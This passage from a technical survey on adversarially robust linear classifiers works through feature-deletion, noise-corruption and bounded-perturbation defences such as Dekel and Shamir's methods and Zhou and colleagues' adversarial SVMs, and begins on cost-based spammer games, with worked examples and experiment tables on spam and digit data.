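
In FDROP, every deletion counts equally toward the adversary's limit, whether it removes a decisive word or a corner pixel that is always black. Dekel and Shamir instead let the designer give each feature j a value vⱼ of zero or more, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. A value can represent how informative a feature is or what it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test. If every value is 1, N is the maximum number of deletions. Dekel and Shamir expanded the work with Lin Xiao into a journal article, published online in 2009 and in print in 2010.

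With unequal values, sorting the contributions no longer finds the worst deletion. Suppose the four features in the running example have values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the adversary can delete features with a total value of at most N = 3. The adversary does the most damage by deleting feature 1, which lowers the margin from 2.4 to 0.9. A greedy adversary that ranked features by contribution per unit of value would delete feature 2 first, after which deleting feature 1 would exceed the limit. It would then delete feature 3 and stop at a margin of 1.4. Finding the best set is a knapsack problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

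### A margin that depends on what survives

Let V be the total value of all the features, and let P = V − N be the least value that can survive an attack. For a set J of surviving features, let V(J) be their total value. With n examples, the training problem is a linear program:

minimise over w, b and ξ:  (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and every set J with V(J) ≥ P:

- yᵢ(b + Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ over j in J) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0
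- |wⱼ| ≤ C for every feature j

In this section C is a cap on the weights, not the SVM's constant for balancing losses against the penalty.

An ordinary SVM requires a margin of 1 on every example. This program requires a margin of 1 only when the adversary has used the whole budget, and a larger margin when more value remains. The table shows some of the constraints for the running example, where V is 6 and P is 3.

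| Features deleted | Value left | Margin demanded | Actual margin | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.4 | None |

The loss is the largest shortfall, 0.1. If any permitted deletion causes an example to be misclassified, that example's loss is at least 1, so the mean loss is at least the training error under attack.

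A real adversary would presumably use its whole budget, but Dekel and Shamir also want to prepare for milder damage. They want the classifier to be more confident when it has more evidence. They consider it natural for the margin to scale with the surviving features when features are redundant, meaning that many carry the same information. Their approach already depends on redundancy, since without it nothing could replace a deleted feature.

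The rising demand also changes which deletions can increase the loss. Deleting feature j lowers the margin by its contribution and the demand by vⱼ/P, so the loss can grow only if the contribution exceeds vⱼ/P. A classifier whose contributions all equal vⱼ/P meets every demand exactly. In the example, those contributions would be 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The program therefore favours classifiers that rely on each feature in proportion to its value.

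### A smaller program and its error

With one constraint for every permitted deletion, this program is far too large to write out. Dekel and Shamir shrink it in the way that FDROP does, by letting the adversary delete fractions of features and then taking the dual. The result is

minimise over w, b, ξ, λ and α:  (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- Pλᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ
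- yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ λᵢvⱼ − αᵢⱼ
- λᵢ, αᵢⱼ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, and |wⱼ| ≤ C

With d features, this program has on the order of nd variables and constraints. The variable λᵢ is the contribution required per unit of surviving value, and αᵢⱼ makes up the difference when feature j contributes less than λᵢ times its value.

Deleting fractions of features gave FDROP's adversary no extra power, but it can help this one. In the running example, a fractional adversary deletes all of feature 2 and two-thirds of feature 1, which uses 3 units of budget. The margin falls to 0.6, below the required 1, so the smaller program assigns a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The solver obtains this loss with λ = 1/6 and α = (0, 0, 0.3, 0.6), since 3 × 1/6 − 0.9 = −0.4.

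Dekel and Shamir prove that the optimal values of the two programs differ by at most C if each example has length at most 1. The fractional adversary always has a best move that leaves at most one feature partly deleted. Fully restoring that feature gives a deletion the real adversary could make, and lowers the loss by at most the feature's contribution. That contribution is at most C because the weight is at most C and the feature's value is at most 1. The smaller program therefore overstates the loss on each example, and so the mean loss, by at most C.

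When every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the two programs have the same solution, because an adversary who has deleted part of a feature always has enough budget left to delete the rest.

Like other enlarged perturbation sets, this one can overestimate the worst-case loss but not underestimate it. But the loss on a misclassified example can be as low as 1, so the bound is not very informative unless C is well below 1.

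### Why a cap spreads the weight

The program does not penalize the squared length of the weights. Dekel and Shamir argue that such a penalty lets a classifier put a large weight on one feature and compensate with small weights elsewhere. If one feature equaled the label, an SVM would probably put most of its weight on that feature.

Capping the absolute value of each weight at C prevents the classifier from relying too heavily on a few features. Suppose features lie between −1 and 1, C is 0.1 and the offset is zero. A margin of 2 then needs at least 20 contributing features, and deleting any one of them lowers the margin by at most 0.1. The cap is a linear constraint, so training remains a linear program.

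### Solving the program

Dekel and Shamir used a general-purpose solver for the 2008 experiments. To keep the computation manageable, they split the training data into chunks, trained on each chunk and averaged the resulting weights. The journal article replaces this with an interior point method designed for the optimization program.

Each iteration of an interior point method solves a system of linear equations, here with about nd unknowns. The variables λᵢ, ξᵢ and αᵢⱼ of one example never appear in another example's constraints, so only the weights and the offset connect the examples. The solver can therefore work in three steps:

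1. Express each example's own d + 2 unknowns in terms of the d + 1 shared ones.
2. Combine the results into one system for the shared unknowns and solve it.
3. Substitute the answer back to recover each example's own unknowns.

Doing this directly takes time proportional to nd³, because each example has a dense matrix with d + 2 rows. Each matrix is the sum of a matrix that is nonzero only on the diagonal and in the last row and column, and the outer product of a vector with itself. With this structure, a standard formula can solve each system in time proportional to d. The whole iteration then takes time proportional to nd² and memory proportional to nd. The number of iterations hardly grows with the size of the problem, and Dekel and Shamir expect 100 to be enough for most problems.

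For SpamBase, their operation count is about 384 million per iteration, while a method whose time grows as (nd)³ would need on the order of 10¹⁶ operations.

Memory remains a problem because the solver holds the whole program at once. A pair of MNIST digits has about 14,000 images of 784 pixels each. Training on all of them would give a constraint matrix with about 55 million nonzero entries, not counting the solver's working variables. Dekel and Shamir needed a server with 16 GB of memory for MNIST.

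These estimates also assume more examples than features. For the emails with 206,908 features in the earlier spam test, the shared system alone would have about 43 billion entries.

### A Perceptron with clipped weights

The second algorithm avoids building the program. It adapts the Perceptron, a method from the 1950s that reads examples one at a time and corrects its weights after mistakes. Starting from zero weights, the new version does the following for each example:

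1. Find the permitted deletion that causes the highest loss for the current weights.
2. If the loss is positive, add yτxⱼ to the weight of each surviving feature j, and yτ to the offset.
3. Move any weight or offset outside the range from −C to C to the nearer end of the range.

The final classifier uses the average of the weights and offsets from every training step. The step size is τ = C√((d + 1)/(2n)). The method is close to the subgradient solver described in "A search routine inside the solver", but it keeps the step size constant and caps each weight instead of limiting the length of the weight vector.

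In the running example with C = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the worst deletion removes feature 1, so its weight stays at 0.5. The other weights would rise from 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, but clipping reduces the 0.6 to 0.5. With the new offset of 0.1, the margin after deleting feature 1 rises from 0.9 to 1.4.

Let ℓᵢ(w, b) be the worst-case loss on example i, measured against the rising demand. If the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, then for any fixed classifier (w*, b*) whose weights and offset respect the cap,

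(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(wᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w*, b*) + C√(2(d + 1)/n)

where (wᵢ, bᵢ) is the classifier just before example i arrives.

The proof uses the squared distance between the current classifier and (w*, b*), which starts at no more than (d + 1)C². Each update lowers the squared distance by at least 2τ times the current classifier's loss minus the loss of (w*, b*), less 2τ². Clipping never increases it, because (w*, b*) lies within the cap. Since the squared distance cannot be negative, the mean difference in loss is at most (d + 1)C²/(2τn) + τ, and the chosen τ minimizes this bound.

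For 14,000 images of 784 pixels, the extra term is about 0.33C. Under the same assumption on the features, C must be at least 1 for a classifier to reach zero loss on both classes. The bound then allows an extra loss of a third or more per example, so it is loose at this scale, although the extra term shrinks as 1/√n.

The proof also assumes that step 1 finds the worst deletion. Sorting is enough to find it when the features have equal values, but when they don't, each step involves solving the knapsack problem described above.

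### Guarantees for new examples

Features are deleted or corrupted only in the test examples, so ordinary learning theory does not apply directly. Dekel and Shamir prove a guarantee for each algorithm.

The guarantee for the linear program covers every classifier that respects the cap. It assumes that features lie between −1 and 1, that each feature's assigned value is positive, and that the classifier has no offset. With high probability, the error under attack on new examples is at most the share of training examples that fail to keep a chosen safety margin under attack, plus an allowance for the limited sample. As in the program, the margin rises with the total value of the surviving features. The allowance grows with the number of features and shrinks with more training examples.

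For 4,601 emails with 57 features, each of value 1, five deletions, C = 0.1 and a safety margin of 1, the allowance is about 8 percentage points at 99% confidence if every training email keeps the margin. If a tenth of them do not, the error bound is about 27%.

The proof also uses the cap. Changing each weight by a small amount proportional to its feature's value uses up only part of the safety margin, whichever features survive. The proof can therefore treat all the classifiers in a small box around the trained one as nearly equivalent, and compare that box's volume with the volume of the larger box that the cap defines.

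With high probability, the averaged Perceptron classifier's expected worst-case loss on a new example exceeds that of the best capped classifier by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. The loss is at least 1 whenever the adversary causes a mistake, so this bound also limits the error rate.

Both results assume that new examples differ from the training data only through permitted deletions. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) studies a later model that covers both altered and missing features and applies to any kind of classifier.

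### Features replaced by noise

A contaminated blood sample replaces several test results in a patient's record with meaningless numbers rather than leaving them blank. Dekel and Shamir model this with an adversary who chooses which features to replace with random noise. They assume that all features and noise lie between −1 and 1 and average zero.

Corrupted features no longer help the classifier, just as if the adversary had deleted them, but their noise also changes the margin by a random amount. On average the noise neither helps nor hurts, and its parts tend to cancel. If N features are corrupt and no weight exceeds C, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the noise lowers the margin by C√(2N ln(1/ε)) or more with probability at most ε. A classifier that keeps a larger margin than this after the worst deletion therefore withstands the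 noise with probability at least 1 − ε.

The table gives the two kinds of damage for C = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| Features corrupted | Largest loss of margin from deletion | Further allowance for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 |

The allowance needed for noise grows with the square root of the number of corrupted features, so quadrupling that number only doubles the allowance. If features are redundant and a fixed share of them is corrupted, the margin left by the intact features grows in proportion to the total number of features, d, while the noise grows only as √d. With enough features, tolerating noise is therefore about as easy as tolerating deletion.

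This reasoning fails if the adversary also chooses the new values, because it can choose values that all push the score in the wrong direction. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) allows the adversary to set a limited number of features to any value. Its defence trains many classifiers on small sets of features and takes a majority vote. If nine classifiers divide 900 features between them, four corrupted features can change at most four of the nine votes.

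Training needs no worst-case search, and any learning algorithm can produce the classifiers. However, each classifier sees few features, and tolerating twice as many corrupted features means roughly halving the number each one sees. In a test on recognising italic characters with 25 classifiers, Mesterharm and colleagues found an error of about 6% on intact data and calculated that corrupting five features could raise it to at most 10%.

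### Tests against a targeted adversary

Dekel and Shamir began with artificial data. They generated 1,000 linearly separable examples with 20 features each, then flipped each label with probability 0.2. They added two more features, each an exact copy of the label after flipping, and gave these two a value of 10 and the others a value of 1. They trained on half of the examples.

With one of the perfect features missing from the test data, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both missing, the SVM's error rose to 0.477, barely better than guessing, while the linear program with N = 20 had an error of 0.22. The flipped labels make an error below about 0.2 impossible using only the other 20 features, so the linear program had learned nearly all it could from them. The test shows how an SVM can neglect useful features, but the designer had told the linear program which two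 features mattered most.

The main experiments used four public datasets and compared both new algorithms with an SVM and with FDROP, trained by the subgradient solver. For each classifier, a simulated adversary ranked the features of every test example by contribution per unit of value and removed those that fit within its limit on total value. This attack uses the classifier's own weights, so it is a much better test of robustness than the random deletions in the earlier experiments. But the attack is greedy, so it can miss the most damaging deletion when features have unequal values. In a second version of each test, the adversary replaced the chosen features with Gaussian noise.

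| Dataset | Features | Result under deletion | Result under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (569 cases) | 10 | All robust methods similar, better than the SVM | No clear difference |
| SpamBase (4,601 emails) | 57 | All robust methods similar, better than the SVM | All robust methods similar, better than the SVM |
| USPS digits (9,298 images) | 256 | New methods best | New methods best |
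| MNIST digits (70,000 images) | 784 | New methods best | New methods best |

The digit results are averages over all 45 pairs of digits. Of the two new methods, the linear program seemed more accurate when features were deleted, and the Perceptron seemed more accurate under noise. Dekel and Shamir consider the Perceptron more practical because it is simpler and its memory use does not grow with the number of examples.

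They attribute the gain over FDROP on digits to redundancy, because neighbouring pixels often carry similar information. The gain may also come from how they valued the features. They set each feature's value by how much information it gave about the label when split at the best single threshold, which made most values nearly equal on SpamBase but very different on MNIST. The new methods used these values during training, whereas FDROP treats all features alike, so it was trained against a different adversary from the one in the test.

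An artificial test with 40 highly redundant features supports this doubt. The linear program did about as well as FDROP when features were deleted, and better only when noise was added.

### The choice of values

Unequal values also made the digit attack milder. When Dekel and Shamir gave every MNIST pixel a value of 1, even a small budget allowed the adversary to "completely devastate" all the classifiers, including their own. A few pixels near the centre of an image distinguish many pairs of digits, and no training method can recover information that the adversary has removed. Giving informative pixels high values rules out the most damaging attacks, because deleting those pixels uses more of the adversary's budget.

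The paper defends this heuristic by suggesting that a designer could use more reliable sensors for important pixels. That makes sense for hardware faults. A spammer may also be reluctant to drop the product's name, but a word's informativeness about the label does not measure that reluctance. The heuristic gives a highly informative word a high value even if the word is easy to replace, which leaves the classifier unprepared for its loss.

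Later work limited the largest weight without using feature values or putting a worst-case search inside the training problem. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared SVMs with different regularisers on spam and malicious PDF files. The SVM trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly against an attacker who changes few features.

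*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) adds a cap to an ordinary SVM for detecting malicious Android apps. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an attacker who knew the weights could reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The same reduction took fifteen changes against the capped SVM, which was only slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware. The researchers chose the size of the cap by simulating worst-case attacks on classifiers already trained with different caps. This tuning still requires computing the adversary's best move, but a designer can get substantial protection without computing it at every step of training, at least when many features are useful.

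Even weights are still only a rough guide to security. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) suggests that evenness may be a poor measure of security because it ignores how the data are distributed. Another reason is that an attacker in the PDF experiment can easily add keywords to a malicious file, but removing them may break the file. One of the classifiers that Demontis and colleagues tested resisted this attack better than the ordinary SVM, even though its weights were less even.

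## Attack ranges and attack targets

FDROP and FSCALE limit how many features the adversary can change. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) instead limit how far each feature can move. They train a linear SVM against one of two adversaries. A free-range adversary can push every feature towards either end of its range. A restrained adversary can push features only towards their values in a legitimate example (the target), and can close a smaller share of the gap when the gap is relatively large.

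### Only malicious examples move

Both adversaries can alter spam but not legitimate mail. This is more realistic than FDROP, whose adversary also deletes words from legitimate messages. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) likewise observes that spammers only want a filter to classify messages as "not spam", and notes that most work on provable robustness protects all classes equally.

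If only one class can be manipulated, the best boundary shifts towards the other class. Suppose there is a single feature, with spam at 4 and legitimate mail at 0. An ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 2. If both classes could move by 1 towards each other, the boundary would stay at 2, but if only spam can move, the best boundary is at 1.5. Legitimate messages then have less room to vary naturally without being blocked. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, therefore recommend a boundary close to the legitimate class, but not so close that the filter blocks too much legitimate mail.

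### Free-range attacks

Let minⱼ and maxⱼ be the smallest and largest values of feature j. The free-range adversary adds δⱼ to the feature, subject to

C_f(minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f(maxⱼ − xⱼ)

where C_f lies between 0 and 1. At C_f = 0 nothing moves, and at C_f = 1 each feature can take any value in its range. The perturbation set is a box, as in "Balls, boxes and ellipsoids around each example", but the example is usually off-centre.

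The signs of the weights again determine the worst corner. The table shows this corner for the running example when each feature can range from 0 to 4.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Value at C_f = 0.5 | Value at C_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Margin | | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The margin falls in proportion to C_f. The adversary causes a hinge loss once C_f exceeds 0.5 and gets the message past the filter once C_f exceeds about 0.86.

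The ranges matter as much as C_f. *SPAM E-mail Database*, the SpamBase documentation by Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), lists one word that makes up 0.77% of an email on average but 33.33% at most. If that word suggested legitimate mail, an adversary with C_f = 0.1 could raise its share from zero to 3.3%, more than four times the average. Zhou and colleagues suggest ignoring extreme values, for example by using the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as limits when a feature is Gaussian.

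To put this adversary into a quadratic program, they use duality, much as Globerson and Roweis did. The most damage the adversary can do to a spam example is the largest value of −w·δ within the limits. The dual of this small linear program is

s = min of C_f Σⱼ [uⱼ(xⱼ − minⱼ) + vⱼ(maxⱼ − xⱼ)] over all u and v with uⱼ − vⱼ = wⱼ and uⱼ, vⱼ ≥ 0

Since −wⱼδⱼ = vⱼδⱼ − uⱼδⱼ, the limits on δⱼ ensure that no permitted move does more damage than this sum. The sum equals the maximum damage when uⱼ is the positive part of wⱼ and vⱼ is the size of its negative part. In the running example, u = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0) and v = (0, 0, 0, 0.1), so at C_f = 0.5 the maximum damage is 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 1.4.

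The training problem is then

minimise over w, b, ξ, s, u and v:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + sᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0
- sᵢ ≥ C_f Σⱼ [uᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − minⱼ) + vᵢⱼ(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ)]
- uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ = ½(1 + yᵢ)wⱼ and uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The factor ½(1 + yᵢ) is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, so legitimate examples keep their ordinary hinge loss.

### Restrained attacks

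A message that changes too much may stop being useful to its sender. Zhou and colleagues compare this to a thief with a stolen credit card, who can avoid notice by making ordinary purchases but gives up some of the profit. Their restrained adversary has a target t and can close at most a share qⱼ of the gap dⱼ = tⱼ − xⱼ:

qⱼ = C_ξ(1 − C_δ|dⱼ|/(|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|))

C_δ and C_ξ both lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_δ makes the attack milder, because it describes a spammer who is less willing to give up the message's usefulness, while a larger C_ξ makes the attack stronger. Zhou and colleagues added C_ξ for classes that lie close together, where the attack can be too strong even at C_δ = 1.

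The table shows the attack on the running example for a target of (1, 1, 1, 2), with C_δ = 0.5 and C_ξ = 1.

| Feature | Original value | Target | Share of gap closed | New value | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |

The margin falls from 2.4 to about 1.23, so the message still has no hinge loss. The adversary does not change a feature if moving it towards the target would raise the margin.

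The target could be the average legitimate message, a real legitimate message, or an artificial one. A spammer who knows little about the recipient's mail may choose badly. In SpamBase, for example, the word "george" suggests legitimate mail only because of whose inbox the messages came from.

The formula is less natural for words that are rare in one class. If a word makes up 2% of a spam message but only 0.01% of the average legitimate one, then at C_δ = 1 the adversary can close about 1% of the gap. The simulated spammer can therefore barely change the most telltale words, which a real spammer has most reason to change.

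For the quadratic program, Zhou and colleagues write the limit as 0 ≤ dⱼδⱼ ≤ eⱼ, with eⱼ = qⱼdⱼ². The dual is then

s = min of Σⱼ eⱼuⱼ over all u and v with (vⱼ − uⱼ)dⱼ = wⱼ and uⱼ, vⱼ ≥ 0

For the first feature in the running example, e is 3 and the smallest permitted u is 0.25, which gives the fall of 0.75 in the table. Replacing the free-range dual with this one gives the second training problem.

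When a feature already equals its target, the gap is zero, and the constraint in the program as printed wrongly forces that feature's weight to zero. In the running example, this would remove the third feature. The error could seriously weaken a spam filter. If a word never occurs in legitimate training mail, its average there is zero, so a single spam message without the word would make the filter ignore the word. The paper's definition of the attack also requires |δⱼ| ≤ |dⱼ|, and keeping this requirement in the program fixes the error.

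### A smaller program

Both programs add two variables per feature for every training example. For 3,500 web pages with 254 features each, this comes to about 1.8 million extra variables.

The adversary's best move does not require them. Each feature has its own limits, so for fixed weights the adversary can choose each move separately:

- Free-range: the damage from feature j is C_f wⱼ(xⱼ − minⱼ) if the weight is positive and C_f|wⱼ|(maxⱼ − xⱼ) if it is negative.
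- Restrained: the damage is qⱼ × max(0, −wⱼdⱼ).

Adding these up takes time proportional to d, without the sorting that FDROP and FSCALE need. Any of the solvers in "A search routine inside the solver" could use these formulas directly.

A designer who prefers a quadratic program can also shrink it by sharing one pair of vectors, u and v, across all spam examples. In the free-range program, the best u and v are the positive and negative parts of the weights, which are the same for every example. The same works for the restrained adversary, because the direction of each gap is fixed before training. The web page problem would then need 508 extra variables instead of 1.8 million.

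### Tests on spam

Zhou and colleagues solved their programs with CVX, a general-purpose package for convex optimisation. They split SpamBase in half and trained on a random 10% of one half, or about 230 emails, then tested on the other half. They did the same with Webspam, a collection of 350,000 web pages, but trained on 2% of one half. They averaged the results over ten runs. During training, the restrained adversary's target was the average legitimate example.

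The test attack deliberately differed from both models. For each malicious test example, the attack picked a legitimate test example at random and moved every feature a fraction f of the way towards the legitimate example's value. The table gives the accuracy on SpamBase.

| Training | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
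| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.593 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.598 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |

At f = 0.5, the free-range SVM trained with C_f = 0.5 made over a third fewer errors than the ordinary SVM, and it was only about one percentage point less accurate without an attack. The restrained results come from separate runs, in which the ordinary SVM scored 0.884 without an attack and 0.761 at f = 0.5.

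These are large gains from a small training set, and they do not depend on correctly guessing the form of the attack. But the test adversary, unlike Dekel and Shamir's, ignores the classifier's weights, so a spammer who had studied the filter could do more damage with smaller changes.

### When the assumed attack is too strong

Zhou and colleagues also generated artificial data with two features and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the first set, the two classes were well separated.

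| Training | No attack | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
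| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

With C_f = 0.9, the classifier is useless even on data that an ordinary SVM separates perfectly, because the free-range attack moves every malicious example towards the same corner of the box, the one with the lowest score. In the running example this corner is (0, 0, 0, 4). At C_f = 1, all the malicious examples reach it, and no legitimate example within the ranges can score lower. Setting all the weights to zero and using the corner's score as the offset would then leave the malicious losses unchanged, would not increase the legitimate losses, and would lower the penalty on the weights. The best classifier therefore gives every example the label of the larger class.

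Training can collapse in this way even when C_f is well below 1. On Webspam, free-range training with C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 scored exactly 0.606 at every attack strength. *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2016) reports that about 60% of Webspam is spam, so these classifiers almost certainly labeled every page as spam.

In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) conclude that free-range training is often too pessimistic and that restrained training performs very well however severe the real attack is. The artificial data only partly support this. The two methods perform almost equally well at settings with the same accuracy on unaltered data, such as C_f = 0.5 and C_δ = 0.3. The restrained model is safer mainly because its strongest tested setting does less harm. On Webspam, the restrained model has a clearer advantage.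 With C_ξ = 0.5, it scored 0.855 without an attack and 0.772 at f = 0.5, while the best free-range scores were 0.814 and 0.732.

Restrained training barely helped on the second artificial dataset, whose classes nearly touched. At f = 0.5 it scored between 0.717 and 0.721, compared with 0.714 for the ordinary SVM. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the data, but a larger gain was possible, since free-range training with C_f = 0.1 reached 0.771 on the same kind of data and lost less than half a percentage point when there was no attack.

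The restrained formula is a more likely cause. These runs used C_δ = 1, which prevents a feature from moving at all if it and its target have opposite signs. Because the artificial data are spread around zero, this may have blocked many of the simulated attacks, which could explain why changing C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 made almost no difference. On Webspam, where word counts are never negative, the same change had a clear effect.

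### Full-strength attacks and false positives

At f = 1, each malicious example becomes an exact copy of a legitimate one, and no classifier can tell them apart. If a filter marks a share p of legitimate examples as spam, it catches about the same share of the copies. With classes of equal size, the accuracy is 0.5 for every p, and every method scores 0.5 on both artificial datasets. On SpamBase, where 39.4% of the emails are spam, the highest possible accuracy is 0.606, which a filter reaches by letting every email through.

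An imperfect attack can be nearly as effective as a perfect one. In *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham used a similar test attack with some added noise against a robust classifier with a curved boundary. At f = 0.5, the robust classifier's error was 14%, compared with 25% for an SVM, but at f = 0.9 the errors were 45% and 49%.

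The scores at f = 1 can still be used to estimate p when the classes are unequal. Accuracy on Webspam at this strength is about 0.606p + 0.394(1 − p). Solving for p gives the following estimates.

| Training on Webspam | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, f = 1 | Legitimate pages marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.871 | 0.428 | 16% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.454 | 28% |
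| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.478 | 40% |

Accuracy without an attack therefore falls only slightly, even though false positives rise substantially. Many filter designers would reject this trade-off. Hopkins and colleagues call false positives very undesirable, and report that a filter that produced none on their data let 20–25% of the spam through.

On SpamBase, by contrast, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 13% at C_δ = 0.9 and 4% at C_δ = 0.1, although these figures are rough because there are so few emails. The classifier trained against the stronger attack lost accuracy because it missed more unaltered spam. This fits the collapse described above, since legitimate mail is the larger class in SpamBase and spam is the larger class in Webspam. A mild simulated attack moves the boundary towards legitimate mail, but a strong one can push the classifier towards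 the more common label.

### Choosing the strength

Zhou and colleagues advise setting C_f to at most 0.3, C_δ to at most 0.5, or C_ξ to at least 0.5. For the restrained model, a designer needs to tune only one of the two constants and can leave the other at 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with attack strengths that experts consider plausible, then increasing the assumed strength until performance is about to deteriorate.

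This procedure is more useful than the fixed values. Without an attack, C_f = 0.3 did not lower accuracy on the well-separated artificial data, but it lowered accuracy on Webspam from 0.874 to 0.760. The paper also says that restrained training does not reduce accuracy on Webspam when there is no attack. This holds for C_ξ = 0.1 and 0.3, but accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.9 points at the recommended values of 0.5 and above. A designer should also track false positives separately while tuning, since overall accuracy can hide them.

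The constant C_f can differ between features, which may help more than tuning a single value for all of them. A spammer can easily add ordinary words but may be unable to change the address of the advertised site. Setting C_f to zero for that address would let the classifier keep relying on it.

The 2019 survey describes a method for designers who cannot tell how aggressive opponents will be. The designer trains several classifiers against different types of adversary and chooses among them at random, with probabilities calculated in advance from a game in which each type of adversary responds to the learner. Kantarcioglu and Xi say worst-case training is pessimistic because it ignores what the adversary wants. The limits in this section represent those motives only crudely, because they let the adversary make any change within them without penalty and rule out all others.

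## Adversaries with costs of their own

Spammers want their mail delivered, which is a different goal from maximising a filter's loss. Every alteration to a message takes effort or loses them sales, and they gain nothing when the filter blocks somebody's legitimate message. The methods in this section therefore give the adversary its own cost function instead of a perturbation set. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and training requires predicting what the adversary would choose.

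### A price for every word

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built an early game of this kind in *Adversarial Classification*. The filter is naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up evidence from each word much as a linear SVM does. The spammer gains a fixed amount when a message gets through and incurs a cost for each change. They find the lowest-cost set of changes that defeats the filter, and make them only if the total cost is less than the gain.

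In the running example, a spammer who can only add copies of the fourth word needs 25 of them to get past the filter. If each copy costs 1 and delivery is worth 20, the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter catches it.

Finding the lowest-cost changes is a knapsack problem, which Dalvi and colleagues solve approximately by rounding the scores and using dynamic programming. The filter then adapts by estimating the probability that the spammer produced each incoming message by altering another spam message, and it counts that probability as evidence of spam.

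The test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The original filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The adapted filter missed 93 against the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. It recovered so fully partly because it was built using the spammer's exact costs and the spammer was still attacking the original filter.

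When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, the game never stabilized. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter soon treated them as harmless again.

### Both sides move at once

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, looked for one in a game where the learner and the adversary move simultaneously. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected and extended the theory. Their adversary is a single "data generator" that represents all senders of mail, honest or not.

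Let x′ᵢ be the altered version of message i, and let ℓ be a loss that falls as the margin grows. With equal weight on every message and no offset, the two cost functions are

learner's cost = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·x′ᵢ) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

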